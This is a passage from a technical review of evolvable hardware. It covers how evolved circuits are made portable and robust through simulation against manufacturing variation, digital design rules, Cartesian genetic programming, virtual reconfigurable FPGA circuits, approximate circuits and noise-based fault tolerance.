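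How closely a simulation matches the chip also depends on how detailed it is. One of Trefzer's circuits behaved roughly like a comparator on the chip and in a simulation that included the resistance of the switches. In a simulation with only plain transistors, the same circuit behaved like an inverter, which turns a high input into a low output and vice versa. Simulating a large circuit with all of the chip's configuration circuitry could take up to a day. A detailed model is slower but lets evolution use more of the chip's physics. A simple model rejects any circuit that uses the switches' resistance, which is useful when engineers want a circuit they can copy onto a different kind of chip.

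Tests on the chip and in the simulator can also miss the same faults if both use the same test signals. Stoica and colleagues describe an evolved NAND gate that worked when its inputs changed within microseconds but gave wrong outputs over seconds. They recommend testing at both timescales, which they also count as mixtrinsic evolution, with two types of analysis replacing the chip and the simulator. They also extended the method to mixtures of software models, since the original version works only for circuits that fit on a reconfigurable chip.

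### Rewarding a mismatch

The same set-up can search for circuits that work on the chip and fail in the simulator. Stoica and colleagues call this divergent evolution and use it to find circuits that rely on physical effects missing from the model. They tried two fitness functions, f_chip / f_sim and f_chip + 1/f_sim. In preliminary experiments, the resulting circuits worked as intended on the chip but did not respond well in simulation.

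Both formulas can rank a nearly useless circuit above one that works well on the chip. A circuit that scores 1.00 on the chip and 0.20 in the simulator gets 5 from the ratio and 6 from the sum, while one that scores 0.10 and 0.01 gets 10 and 100.1. Dividing by f_sim can outweigh the chip score unless the fitness scale keeps f_sim well above zero. The difference f_chip − f_sim avoids this problem, giving 0.80 to the first circuit and 0.09 to the second.

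Divergent evolution could be useful for finding errors in a simulator, because each circuit it produces is one the simulator models incorrectly. It looks riskier for designing products, since engineers cannot use that simulator to analyse the result. But the Heidelberg gates show that an effect can be missing from the model and still be present on every chip tested. Averaging f_chip over several chips before subtracting f_sim would favour such effects.

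## Evolving against simulated manufacturing variation

A circuit that works only when two of its transistors match will still pass in a simulation of one typical chip. A simulator can also change the transistors between tests, so that each test is in effect run on a different chip. This is cheaper than buying chips, and it gives the experimenter slow or badly matched chips on demand. Stoica and colleagues credit David Horrocks with the first attempt at this, in 1996, which scored each circuit by its average fitness over many process variations.

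### Corners and random draws

One way to represent manufacturing variation is to simulate extreme cases. Most chips contain n-type and p-type transistors, and designers model fast and slow versions of each. A corner is an operating condition that combines the extreme permitted values of several parameters, such as slow transistors, a low supply voltage and a high temperature. *PVTSizing 2.0* (Kong, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses 45 conditions, which combine five process settings (both types typical, both fast, both slow, and the two fast-slow mixtures), three supply voltages within 10 percent of nominal, and three temperatures from −40 to 125 °C.

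A corner makes every n-type transistor in the circuit equally fast or slow, so corner simulations can't show whether a circuit depends on two of them matching. Monte Carlo sampling can, because it draws random parameters for each transistor separately. Combining the two approaches multiplies the number of simulations. Fifty random draws at each of nine combinations of voltage and temperature require 450 simulations per candidate, or 900 if each is run with both a light and a heavy load.

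With ξ for one random draw of all the transistor parameters, some possible fitness rules are:

| Rule | F(c) |
|---|---|
| Worst corner | the smallest f(c, e) over the corners |
| Mean over draws | (1/N) × Σ f(c, ξⱼ) |
| Worst draw | the smallest of the N values f(c, ξⱼ) |
| Estimated yield | the share of the N draws in which c meets every specification |

A circuit's minimum score is less dependable over random draws than over fixed corners, because it depends on the number of draws and on luck. A circuit that fails on 10 percent of chips has a 35 percent chance of passing ten draws and a 0.5 percent chance of passing fifty. One that fails on 1 percent of chips has about a 60 percent chance of passing all fifty.

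Yield, the probability that a manufactured circuit meets its specifications, is what a manufacturer cares about most, but it can be an awkward fitness score. Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-Efficient Analog Circuit Yield Optimization via Monte Carlo Zeroth-Order Gradient Estimation*, point out that a small change to a design often leaves every draw on the same side of the pass mark, so the estimated yield doesn't change. Scoring how far each draw is from the pass mark gives more information. But in their tests CMA-ES, a widely used evolution strategy, reached a mean yield 0.24 higher when it optimised the estimated yield directly than when it optimised a smooth score based on those distances. Evolution needs only a ranking of designs, and a smooth score can rank them slightly differently from yield.

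### A gate evolved in simulation and made in silicon

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory evolved a small logic gate in simulation and then had it manufactured. The gate could act as a NAND or a NOR, depending on whether its supply was 1.8 or 3.3 volts, which no conventional design did. The fitness test used only nominal temperature and supply voltages, and a simplified model of transistors from Hewlett-Packard's 0.5-micrometre process, so it included no manufacturing variation.

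An OR gate from an earlier experiment had passed a test that applied its four input combinations in one fixed order, but it responded very slowly to input changes the test left out. The new test therefore covered every input change that should alter the output. Each simulation also ran for 1.5 seconds of circuit time, to catch gates that work only over microseconds.

The rule that inputs could connect only to control terminals made it easier for gates to drive one another. A transistor's control terminal draws almost no steady current, unlike the two terminals at the ends of its current-carrying channel. In an AND gate evolved without the rule, the inputs fed the channels, and the output voltage degraded when the gate had to drive a copy of itself. Loading every candidate with a copy of itself would also expose this problem, but the simulations would take longer. With the connection rule,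 gates that could drive one another evolved almost ten times faster.

It does exclude some useful circuits. In *Acceleration of Transistor-Level Evolution using Xilinx Zynq Platform*, Mrazek and Vasicek evolved an XOR gate with six transistors instead of the usual eight. The gate turned out to be a known human design that passes an input signal through transistor channels.

Most of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory runs used 40 candidates and 400 generations. Circuits began with three or four transistors and could grow to 30. The winning gate was more compact than a separate NAND and NOR with a switch between them. Stoica and colleagues then simulated it under conditions that had played no part in its evolution:

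| | During evolution | In later simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor model | Simplified | The manufacturer's full model, and a model of another 0.5-micrometre process |
| Supply voltage | Nominal | 10 percent above and below nominal |
| Temperature | Nominal | −20 and 200 °C |
| Load | 40 picofarads | A copy of the gate |

The gate passed these tests. It was tested at 1 kHz during evolution, but with a lighter load it worked at 1 MHz. The laboratory then had it manufactured in the Hewlett-Packard process. The chip matched the simulation, both when one gate drove another and for all possible input sequences. Stoica and colleagues describe it as the first circuit with an evolved topology (arrangement of components) to be made as a dedicated chip.

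This is good evidence that a simulator can predict the behavior of a logic gate evolved under these restrictions. It is much weaker evidence about yield, because the paper compares waveforms and doesn't report how results vary across chips. It also doesn't show that evolving against variation works, since the robustness tests were run after evolution. Most of the gates the laboratory evolved under nominal conditions passed similar voltage and temperature tests, but some didn't. For small logic gates, evolving several candidates and discarding the fragile ones may be enough.

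### Logic cells for uneven transistors

In transistors a few tens of nanometres long, the random positions of individual impurity atoms noticeably change the voltage at which a transistor turns on, so even neighbours on the same chip differ. Researchers at the University of Glasgow simulated such transistors in three dimensions, atom by atom, and turned the results into libraries of transistor models. Their program RandomSPICE uses these libraries to make randomised copies of a circuit for an ordinary simulator.

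At the University of York, Walker, Hilder and Tyrrell (2008) used it to evolve unconventional logic gates in *Evolving Variability-Tolerant CMOS Designs*. Several gates worked, but the paper reports signs of variability tolerance only for an inverter. In *Evolving Variability Tolerant Logic*, Hilder (2010) describes evolving AND and OR gates from scratch, with 20 randomised copies per candidate, in a run that took about twenty days and 3.4 million simulations. The resulting gates scored better than conventional ones, but the fitness function measured only the output voltage, and the gates wasted so much power through short circuits that they were useless in practice.

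Hilder then kept the topology of existing gates and let evolution change only the transistor widths. The most thorough experiment began with four cells from the Nangate 45-nanometre library, a standard set of ready-made logic gates, and simulated them with models of 35-nanometre transistors. It tested each candidate on 50 random draws. A circuit that failed on any draw ranked below all those that worked on every draw. The algorithm compared working circuits on five quantities: the mean, range and standard deviation of the slowest delay, how evenly the gate switched, and the mean power. It favoured circuits that no other candidate matched or beat on all five, rather than adding the quantities into one score.

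Each run lasted 100 generations, which comes to about 4,000 candidates and 200,000 simulations. Hilder picked one evolved version of each cell and simulated it 100,000 times, along with the original:

| Cell | Improvement in mean slowest delay | Improvement in mean power | Improvement in range of slowest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer | 12.6% | 14.5% | 91.7% |
| NAND | 1.4% | 7.1% | 10.8% |
| OR | 11.8% | 4.0% | 96.1% |
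| XOR | 9.0% | 27.6% | 32.1% |

The percentages in the last column make the improvements look larger than they are, because they are relative to the new range. The OR gate's range roughly halved, from 5.0 to 2.6 picoseconds. The NAND gate improved little, probably because its designers had already optimised such a small and common cell.

These figures are for delay and power. Calculating yield would require a deadline for each gate, but the slowest simulated gates give some idea of the benefit. Five of the 100,000 original OR gates were more than 20 percent slower than average. A chip with a million such gates would contain about 50 that slow, and one on a critical path could make the chip miss its target speed. The slowest evolved OR gate was only about 10 percent slower than the evolved average.

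Walker, Hilder, Reid and colleagues (2011) also report in *The evolution of standard cell libraries for future technology nodes* that evolved transistor widths improved speed and power and reduced the effect of variation in turn-on voltage. Evolved topologies did less well. In Hilder's tests, the slowest delay of a low-power evolved XOR gate ranged from 190 to 322 picoseconds, compared with 80 to 86 picoseconds for a conventional XOR optimised for speed. Much of this difference may come from transistor width, because narrow transistors save power but vary more.

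Designers can also reduce variation without changing any cells. *Standard cell library tuning for variability tolerant designs* proposes choosing from an existing library the cells that make a design less sensitive to local differences, and tests this on a microprocessor.

### Why the circuits stay small

Larger circuits take longer to simulate because more transistors mean more equations to solve, and each extra input doubles the number of input combinations. The search also gets harder because there are more possible designs. Hilder's NAND gate had 225,625 possible combinations of transistor widths, the XOR gate had about 10¹², and a flip-flop, a one-bit memory with 24 transistors, had about 10³². Testing against random variation multiplies the simulation time for each candidate by the number of random draws.

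Mrazek and Vasicek, at Brno University of Technology, measured the time to evaluate one candidate NAND gate:

| Method | 4 inputs | 7 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| ngSPICE, an ordinary circuit simulator | 49 milliseconds | 237 milliseconds |
| Simplified simulator in software | 34 microseconds | 253 microseconds |
| Simplified simulator in FPGA logic | 2 microseconds | 11 microseconds |

Their longest runs tested up to 2 million candidates. Simulating that many four-input candidates in ngSPICE would take about 27 hours, or 57 days with 50 draws for each. With seven inputs, 50 draws each would take about nine months. The FPGA could test 2 million four-input candidates once each in about 4 seconds if it also generated them. Sending each one from the processor raised the time per candidate from 2 to 41 microseconds.

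The simplified simulator is this fast because it leaves out most of the physics. It represents a signal as one of seven levels, such as a full 1, a weakened 1 or a short circuit. It doesn't model random differences between transistors or delays in picoseconds, so it can't be used to select for variability tolerance. It could still serve as a first filter, rejecting gates with the wrong logic before the slower tests begin.

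Hilder tried a different kind of staged testing, using identical transistors for the first 200 to 1,000 generations and 50 random draws for another 50 generations. This made the runs feasible on one workstation, but Hilder considered it a serious compromise because the first stage selected for speed and power without accounting for variation. The Nangate experiment used random draws from the beginning. A cluster of 48 processor cores made this practical and, in benchmarks, ran up to 25 times as fast as a single thread on the workstation. The final 100,000-draw analysis ran on a larger shared system and took less than eight hours.

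### Automated sizing in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on analogue circuits concentrates on sizing, which means choosing component dimensions for an existing topology. *AnalogScout* (2026) addresses a common version of the problem, minimising power under typical conditions while meeting every specification at every corner. Some methods still evolve populations of designs for different corners and share information between the populations. Others use machine learning to reduce the number of simulations.

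Kong and colleagues use one neural network to propose component sizes and another to predict how well a design will perform at each corner. A separate statistical search suggests further designs close to those already tested. The program simulates the typical corner, the corners that currently fail and a few others. It accepts a design only after that same design has passed at every corner, since different designs may pass at different corners.

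The method succeeded in all 40 runs, ten on each of four circuits, while five optimisers from a widely used commercial design program each succeeded in 20 to 23. The largest circuit, an amplifier with 42 adjustable values and 45 conditions, needed an average of 2,964 simulations. That many simulations would cover only about 66 candidates if each were tested under all 45 conditions. When the language model GPT-6 Astra suggested which components to adjust together, the average fell to 1,914. The older GPT-5.5 made almost no difference.

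Kong and colleagues use far fewer simulations than the 200,000 Hilder used for cells with at most ten widths, but the tasks differ because Kong and colleagues stop at the first design that passes and use corners instead of random draws. In *PPAAS*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025) train a policy for the broader task of meeting many different specifications across corners. They report about 4.1 times better simulation efficiency than existing methods.

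Tan and colleagues provide a more direct comparison with evolution, using random draws. Their method changes a design slightly in a random direction and in the opposite direction, and simulates both versions with the same random transistors. The difference in score shows which way to move, and each step averages four such pairs. They counted how many simulations each method needed to reach a mean yield of 0.95 on 80 new draws:

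| Amplifier | Tan and colleagues | CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|
| One stage | 200 | 800 |
| Three stages | 200 | More than 3,200 |
| Five stages | 100 | 800 |
| Two stages, with compensation | 100 | 100 |
| Three stages, with compensation | 50 | 400 |

Evolution matched the new method on one circuit and needed at least four times as many simulations on the others. CMA-ES used ten simulations to estimate each candidate's yield, so scoring a whole population took many. Evolution no longer looks like the best choice for sizing a known circuit when only a few simulations are possible. These comparisons don't cover the search for new topologies, where evolution can still make small random changes to the wiring but there is no gradient to follow.

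### Variation missing from the model

All these methods protect a circuit only against the variation they model. Tan and colleagues' method needs a known distribution of process parameters to draw from, and the details of that distribution can matter. When they made related transistor parameters vary together instead of independently, the yield of one unoptimised amplifier fell from 0.219 to 0.172, while the yield of another rose from 0.641 to 0.750. Their method still reached its target on both circuits, but a designer who assumed the wrong correlations would have misjudged both starting designs.

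Hilder's 100,000 simulations precisely estimate how the cells behave with the Glasgow transistors, but they can't show whether a factory's transistors vary in the same way, and neither could more simulations from the same model. Ageing may be another gap, since evolving with a model of fresh transistors doesn't select for circuits that wear well.

The test signals can also be wrong. Hilder's evolved flip-flop at first appeared to be over 30 percent faster than the standard design and to use 25 percent less power, in a test that let the data and clock inputs change at the same moment. In normal use the data must change first, and the evolved flip-flops failed a more realistic test. Every random draw had used the same faulty signals, so more draws would only have made the misleading result look more certain.

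## Restricting evolution to digital logic

The methods described so far let evolution build circuits that depend on the details of a chip, and rely on the fitness test to remove those circuits. Gordon and Bentley's other route to portability is to search only among types of circuit that engineers already know to be portable, which in practice usually means digital circuits.

### Why digital circuits move between chips

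MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Digital Abstraction* (2017) introduces the subject with a chain of analogue blocks, each of which should copy or invert a voltage. Variations in manufacturing and environment give every block a small error. A slightly wrong voltage is indistinguishable from a correct voltage that represents a slightly different value, so each block passes on the error it receives and adds its own. The total error therefore grows with the length of the chain.

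A digital gate removes small errors in its input voltage. One inverter in the course outputs at most 0.5 volts for a 0 and at least 3.5 volts for a 1. An input of up to 1 volt counts as a 0, and an input of 3 volts or more counts as a 1. The wire between two such gates can therefore pick up half a volt of noise without changing the result. If the input is between 1 and 3 volts, the gate may output anything.

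This only works if the gate amplifies. When the input rises by 2 volts, from 1 to 3, the output has to fall by at least 3 volts, from 3.5 to 0.5, so the gate must magnify the change by a factor of at least 1.5 on average. Real gates are high-gain amplifiers, as Gordon and Bentley point out in *On Evolvable Hardware*, and their outputs quickly reach one end of the range or the other. If heat or a manufacturing difference moves the switching threshold from 2.0 to 2.1 volts, the output for a valid input is still a valid 0 or 1.

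While a gate is switching, though, its output passes through the range that has no meaning, and it may change more than once because signals arrive by paths of different lengths. How long this takes varies between chips. Three design rules stop anything from acting on a signal too early:

- Feedback loops may only run through clocked memory. In any other loop, the final state can depend on which signal arrives first, or the loop may never settle.
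- The circuit keeps its state in flip-flops, which copy their input only when a shared clock ticks.
- The clock period must be longer than the slowest path between flip-flops plus the setup time, during which a flip-flop's input must be steady before the tick. The input must also stay steady for a short hold time afterwards.

Suppose the slowest path has four gates with a maximum delay of 2 nanoseconds each, and the setup time is 1 nanosecond. The clock period must then exceed 9 nanoseconds. With a period of 10 nanoseconds, a chip whose gates take 1.2 nanoseconds and a chip whose gates take 2 nanoseconds store the same bits, provided that both meet the hold time. The same difference in delay could upset an evolved oscillator.

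The manufacturer guarantees the voltages and maximum delays for every chip it sells, over a stated range of temperatures and supply voltages. A circuit that follows the rules therefore has the same score, f(c, e), for every e in that range. Testing it on one chip or in a logic simulator gives its score for all the chips, even though simulated gates lack the noisy analogue behaviour of real ones. The guarantee does not cover circuits that break the rules, such as Thompson's original tone discriminator.

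### Removing unsafe settings from the genotype

The safest way to impose these rules is to use a genotype that can encode only circuits that follow them. Gordon and Bentley describe an early example from the Electrotechnical Laboratory in Tsukuba, Japan. Its researchers evolved circuits for the Lattice GAL16V8, a small programmable chip that wore out after about 10,000 reprogrammings. Thompson's run of 250,000 tests would have worn out about 25 of these chips, so the laboratory tested its candidates in a logic simulator. The genotype couldn't encode feedback, so a real chip would eventually settle to the simulated output, after a delay that depended on the chip.

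The same laboratory later evolved a circuit with four internal states, this time using the fitness score to reward proper state-machine behaviour. Working state machines appeared only towards the end of the runs. When a rule is applied through the fitness function, the search can still spend time on circuits that break it.

At the FPGA maker Xilinx, Levi and Guccione (1999), in *GeneticFPGA*, applied the rules to the configuration of mainstream FPGAs. They evolved an 8-bit counter and several frequency dividers, and describe their methods as producing circuits that are "neither temperature, voltage, nor silicon dependent". Levi and Guccione's patent *Method and apparatus for remotely evolving configuration bitstreams* (2002) lists what they removed from the genotype. Evolution could not change:

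- the ports that set or reset a flip-flop without waiting for the clock
- the clock input of a flip-flop
- the signal that enables a flip-flop's clock
- the setting that turns a flip-flop into a latch, which can pass changes through between ticks
- the source of a cell's output, which had to be a flip-flop
- the source of a cell's inputs, which had to be clocked signals.

Under the last two restrictions, a signal passes through the logic of only one cell between ticks, so every path is short and the timing rule is easy to meet.

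An evolved circuit can also destroy these chips if two of its outputs drive the same wire to opposite voltages, which was impossible on Thompson's XC6216. One remedy in the patent is to use only wires that have a single possible driver, but this excludes the chip's longer wires.

The patent also proposes moving the population to another area or another chip between generations, to make the results less dependent on any one device. That seems unnecessary for fully clocked circuits, but it would be more useful with the patent's second genotype, which allows some unclocked settings. Banning unclocked settings may not always be necessary, since Thompson and Layzell's tone discriminator became digital when they provided a clock without requiring its use.

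### Decoding a genotype

Cartesian genetic programming prevents loops by allowing a gate to take its inputs only from the circuit's inputs or from gates in earlier columns of a grid. As Sekanina explains in *Evolutionary hardware design*, it represents a circuit as a list of whole numbers, three for each two-input gate. The first two identify the sources of the gate's inputs and the third selects its function. The last few numbers in the list select the circuit's outputs.

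Here is a made-up genotype for a circuit with two inputs, six gates in a single row and two outputs:

Inputs A and B are numbered 0 and 1, so the gates are numbered from 2 to 7. Function 0 is NOR, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 0. Function 1 is NAND, which outputs 0 only if both inputs are 1.

| Gate | Numbers | Meaning | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 1 1 | A NAND B | 0 only if A and B are both 1 |
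| 3 | 0 2 1 | A NAND gate 2 | 0 only if A is 1 and B is 0 |
| 4 | 1 2 1 | B NAND gate 2 | 0 only if B is 1 and A is 0 |
| 5 | 3 4 1 | gate 3 NAND gate 4 | 1 if A and B differ |
| 6 | 2 2 1 | gate 2 NAND gate 2 | 1 only if A and B are both 1 |
| 7 | 0 5 0 | A NOR gate 5 | not connected to an output |

The final 5 and 6 make gates 5 and 6 the outputs. The circuit is a half adder, which adds two bits. Gate 5 gives the sum and gate 6 gives the carry. If A and B are both 1, gate 2 outputs 0, gates 3 and 4 output 1, gate 5 outputs 0 and gate 6 outputs 1. Written with the carry first, the result is 10, which is binary for two.

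Sekanina's fitness function counts the correct output bits over all possible inputs and, if all are correct, adds the number of unused gates. The half adder produces all 8 bits correctly and leaves one gate unused, so it scores 9. If a mutation changes the last number from 6 to 7, the carry is wrong for two of the four input combinations and the score falls to 6. Changing gate 6 from NAND to NOR makes no difference, because either function inverts a signal that arrives at both inputs.

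No mutation can create a loop. Gate 4, for instance, can take its inputs only from 0, 1, 2 or 3. Gate delays also don't appear in the genotype or the score, so evolution can't rely on them.

Testing every input combination becomes impractical as circuits grow. A circuit with 80 inputs would take about 38 billion years to test at a million combinations per second. *Evolutionary Approach to the Implementation Problem* (Sekanina, 2005) puts the practical limit for evolution with single gates at around 100 gates.

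Evolution can handle larger circuits if it starts from a correct design and only has to simplify it. Vasicek and Sekanina used a logic solver to check whether each mutated circuit was equivalent to the original, without trying every input. They applied this to benchmark circuits, some with over 100 inputs and 1,000 gates. After 12 hours on each circuit, the evolved circuits had on average 25 percent fewer gates than those from conventional design tools.

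### Building from larger blocks

The numbers in a genotype can also stand for larger blocks. For image filters, Sekanina uses blocks that take two 8-bit numbers and output a third, such as their sum, average, maximum or minimum. Each block is an ordinary digital circuit, and connecting blocks without loops produces another digital circuit, so the evolved filter remains portable.

An evolved filter of this kind corresponds to 1,000 to 5,000 gates, although its genotype describes only a few dozen blocks. According to Sekanina, nobody had evolved a useful filter of this type from single gates. However, the designer has to know which blocks suit the task, and Thompson argued that coarse blocks can make the search harder.

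### A reconfigurable circuit inside an FPGA

Simulating these networks in software is safe but slow, and loading each one into an FPGA as a new configuration file is slow too. Sekanina's solution is the virtual reconfigurable circuit. The designer loads one fixed configuration that builds an array of programmable elements from the FPGA's ordinary logic. Evolution then changes only the array's settings, not the FPGA's configuration.

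Each element has three multiplexers, switches that connect one of several sources to an output. Two of them select the element's inputs. The element calculates several functions of those inputs, and the third multiplexer selects which result to pass on. In Sekanina's simplest example, each input has four possible sources and there are four functions, so an element needs two bits for each input and two for the function, or six in total. A configuration register built from flip-flops holds these bits for the whole array, and its outputs control the multiplexers directly. Writing new bits to the register creates a new circuit.

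The search algorithm runs on the same chip. One unit copies a stored genotype, flips a few of its bits and writes the result to the register. A fitness unit applies the test inputs, compares the outputs with the correct ones and returns a score. If the new genotype scores better than its parent, it replaces the parent in memory. The chip prepares the next candidate while it tests the current one.

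Sekanina first built an array of 80 single-bit elements in eight columns. An 880-bit register gave each element 11 bits, enough to choose each input from 16 sources and the function from eight. Loading a complete circuit took eight clock cycles. All 100 runs evolved a correct multiplier for two 3-bit numbers, taking 14.3 seconds on average at 100 MHz. An average run tested about 20 million candidates. Uploading that many to the iCE40 would have taken more than two years at the 3.5 seconds per upload that Whitley and colleagues measured.

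It did less well on random functions of six inputs, finding correct circuits in 97 of 100 runs for functions with two outputs but in none for functions with three or more. Sekanina attributes this both to the limited number of elements and connections and to an inefficient search.

### The image filters

For image filtering, Sekanina used arrays of 4 × 8 to 7 × 8 blocks. To calculate each new pixel, the array reads the old pixel and its eight neighbours. The fitness unit compares the filtered image with a clean original and adds up the differences. The chip tests about 775 filters per second with a 256 × 256 image and a 50 MHz clock, and about 6,300 with a 128 × 128 image and a 100 MHz clock.

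Sekanina ran the search 500 times for each kind of noise, using a 4 × 8 array. The table shows the average error per pixel, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 255:

| Noise | Best evolved on the chip | Average of 500 runs | Best evolved in software | Conventional filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of pixels black or white | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 2.95 |
| 5% of pixels random | 1.11 | 1.65 | 1.08 | 2.98 |
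| Gaussian (small errors everywhere) | 6.36 | 6.73 | 6.24 | 6.43 |

Evolved filters did much better than the conventional median filter when only a few pixels were damaged, probably because a median filter also alters many undamaged pixels. For Gaussian noise, the best evolved filter was only slightly better than a conventional averaging filter, and the average run produced a worse one. Evolved filters are specialised for one kind of noise, while the conventional ones are general.

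The filters evolved on the chip and in software have similar errors, as expected if evolution can't use the chip's physics. Sekanina accepts that this architecture is very unlikely to produce a circuit that evolution in software could not. But its results are easy to transfer to other platforms. The array is written in a hardware description language, which design tools can compile for other FPGAs, and the evolved settings can be translated into a separate circuit or a computer program.

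Registers between the array's columns also help, because they limit a signal to one block per clock cycle, whatever the genotype. A single timing check of the array therefore covers every circuit that can evolve in it.

### The area taken up by multiplexers

The complete filter system, including the search algorithm, used 36 percent of the FPGA's lookup tables with the smallest array and 61 percent with the largest. The 24 extra blocks needed 7,422 more lookup tables, about 309 each.

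Sekanina gives no separate figure for the multiplexers, but by a rough estimate they use 160 of the 309 lookup tables in each block, or about half. Each of a block's two inputs has up to 16 possible sources (nine pixels and up to seven blocks in the previous column), and each signal is 8 bits wide. Choosing one bit from 16 takes about eight lookup tables on this chip, so the two inputs need about 2 × 8 × 8 = 128. Choosing between eight functions takes about 32 more. Most of the functions a block calculates also go unused in any one circuit.

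Fixed wiring avoids most of this overhead. Each element in Sekanina's array for sorting networks (circuits that put their inputs in order) can sort two bits, swap them or pass them straight through. An element takes only two lookup tables, and 1,944 of them fitted on the same chip. But the array is of little use for anything except sorting.

Another option is to rewrite part of the FPGA's own configuration while the rest keeps running. Salvador, Otero and colleagues compared the two approaches for an image-processing array and reported that the virtual circuit is much faster to reconfigure but uses more chip resources. The choice depends on how long each candidate takes to test, since saving a few milliseconds on reconfiguration hardly matters if a test lasts a second.

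If a product doesn't need to keep evolving, the designer can avoid the overhead by extracting the finished filter and compiling it without the array. Sekanina reports that a typical evolved filter for black and white pixel noise then uses 25 percent fewer FPGA resources than a standard median filter. Its quality was also 5 decibels better on average over 25 test images.

### Failures the digital rules allow

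The manufacturer's guarantee applies only within the stated range. In the earlier example, with a 9-nanosecond path and a 10-nanosecond clock, the circuit fails if heat or a low supply voltage slows the gates by more than 12.5 percent beyond their guaranteed maximum delay. A flip-flop then copies its input before the signal has settled and may store the wrong bit. As a result, a circuit can score perfectly at one temperature and give wrong answers a few degrees higher. A slower clock gives signals more time to settle, but it doesn't prevent hold-time violations, in which a signal changes too soon after a clock tick.

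Digital rules also don't ensure that a circuit handles inputs the fitness test leaves out. Miller and Thomson's multipliers failed to generalise whether evolution used changing subsets of the inputs or the same subset throughout. The same researchers had some success with square-root circuits when the missing cases mainly affected the least significant bits, where mistakes matter less. Sekanina found that 128 × 128 training images gave filters that worked on other pictures, while smaller images gave filters specialised for the training image. Every chip will repeat an error of this kind, so testing on more chips won't reveal it.

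The rules also assume a working chip. A gate permanently stuck at 0 outputs a valid digital signal, but often the wrong one. A fault in an FPGA's configuration memory can break a multiplexer in a virtual reconfigurable circuit. In experiments on models of these circuits, Sekanina found them less sensitive to such faults than the large area they occupy would suggest, but does not claim that they make a system more dependable.

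### Approximate circuits in 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent work on evolving digital logic concerns approximate circuits, which take up less area or use less power but produce slightly wrong results. One application is neural networks, which can tolerate small errors in their multiplications.

*Genetic Programming with Transformer-Based Mutation for Approximate Circuit Design* (Galeta and Sekanina, 2026) evolves circuits that multiply two 8-bit numbers. The search starts from an exact multiplier and reduces its estimated area, rejecting any candidate whose largest error exceeds a chosen limit or that gets a multiplication by zero wrong. A neural network trained on existing approximate multipliers suggests which gate to change and how, and the algorithm alternates these suggestions with random mutations. For several error limits, the evolved multipliers had a better trade-off between error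 and area than the best circuits in EvoApproxLib, a public library of evolved designs.

These multipliers have only 65,536 possible inputs, and an accepted circuit has to pass on all of them. For larger circuits, *Multi-Objective Coevolution of Prompts and Templates for Circuit Approximation* (2026) notes that designers either use formal methods, which can establish the error mathematically, or estimate it. An estimate can miss a rare large error. *AxMED* (2025) combines evolution with formal analysis to design approximate median filters. Its algorithm first shrinks an exact filter to a target area, then considers both cost and quality. Like Galeta and Sekanina's method, it forbids loops.

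Such an approximate circuit keeps its function, including its exact errors, when moved to another device, but it may not keep its savings. Designers often develop approximate circuits for application-specific chips, where each gate they remove saves area. On an FPGA, removing one gate from a group that fits in a single lookup table saves nothing. *AMG* (2023) compiled multipliers from an earlier version of the library for a Xilinx FPGA and found that most did not give gains similar to those on application-specific chips. *Xel-FPGAs* (2023) cites approximate circuits that save up to 70 percent of the energy on application-specific chips but little on FPGAs, where some use more energy than the exact version.

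The survey *Evolutionary Algorithms in Approximate Computing* (2021) is more optimistic, reporting that FPGA design tools preserve evolved simplifications almost perfectly as long as the circuits are not small. An 8-bit multiplier may be too small for this to apply. The survey also describes a bus-interface circuit in which evolution cut the number of lookup tables by 40 percent without introducing errors, so conventional tools can leave a lot of room for improvement. For an FPGA product, it makes sense to count lookup tables instead of gates in the fitness function, and to recheck the savings before moving the design to a different type of chip.

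## Adding noise and component failures to the fitness test

A circuit that follows digital rules can still fail when a gate breaks. Engineers usually guard against this with spare copies of the circuit. In *Evolving Fault Tolerant Systems*, Thompson suggested making fault tolerance part of the task instead, so that evolution finds circuits that are insensitive to faults. The fitness test then has to include broken components. The same approach works for noise. If each test disturbs voltages or delays at random, a circuit that depends on an exact voltage or delay usually scores badly.

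### Narrow and broad peaks

Suppose a circuit's fitness depends on one delay. The fitness is h when the delay is ideal and falls in a straight line to zero when the delay is wrong by w percent. If each test changes the delay by a random amount of up to a percent in either direction, the average score is

In a made-up example, circuit N has a narrow peak (h = 1.00, w = 2) and circuit B has a lower, broad one (h = 0.90, w = 100).

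| Largest disturbance | Average score of N | Average score of B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 0.2% | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 5% | 0.20 | 0.88 |
| 20% | 0.05 | 0.81 |

B overtakes N once the disturbance exceeds about 0.4 percent. More noise widens the gap at first, but it also starts to lower B's score and makes individual tests less reliable.

### Messy gates

Miller and Hartmann, in *Untidy Evolution*, evolved circuits from simulated gates that add noise to their own outputs. They started from a multiplexer, which passes on input a if its control input c is 0 and input b if c is 1. The output of their "messy" version is

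where r is a random number between −1 and 1, different for each gate, and m sets the noise level for the whole circuit. Signals inside the circuit can take any value, and only the final outputs are rounded to 0 or 1. With m = 0, the gate is an ordinary digital multiplexer.

Unlike an ordinary digital gate, a messy gate passes on the error in the input it selects and adds its own. Miller and Hartmann did not intend this as a realistic model of electronics. With m = 0.25, a chain of two gates cannot push a correct output past the rounding threshold of 0.5. A chain of three does so with a probability of 1 in 48, and a chain of four with a probability of 1 in 24.

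The task was to multiply two 2-bit numbers, which takes 4 output bits for each of 16 input combinations, or 64 bits in all. With noise, the algorithm tested each candidate with 15 sets of random values and stopped when a circuit got all 64 bits right with every set. This took more than 30,000 generations at m = 0.25, compared with an average of 2,000 without noise.

In *Evolving messy gates for fault tolerance*, Miller and Hartmann report that the finished circuits still averaged between 63 and 64 correct bits over 50 new sets of random values. A small drop is expected, because a circuit that fails with 5 percent of sets has a 46 percent chance of passing 15 of them, and the run stops the first time a circuit does so. Circuits evolved with more noise also did better when the noise rose above the level they had evolved with, but no group was more than about 1.5 bits from the average.

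More noise tended to produce smaller circuits, probably because each extra gate adds another error. These small circuits were not clearly better at tolerating gates stuck at 1. Miller and Hartmann then rewarded size to get circuits that used all 30 available gates, and accepted some imperfect ones. Among these, the circuits evolved with m = 0.25 lost correct bits more slowly than those evolved without noise as the number of stuck gates rose from 0 to 6, although their fitness test had not included stuck gates. Circuits evolved with stuck gates in the fitness test tolerated them better still, but evolving them took more computation.

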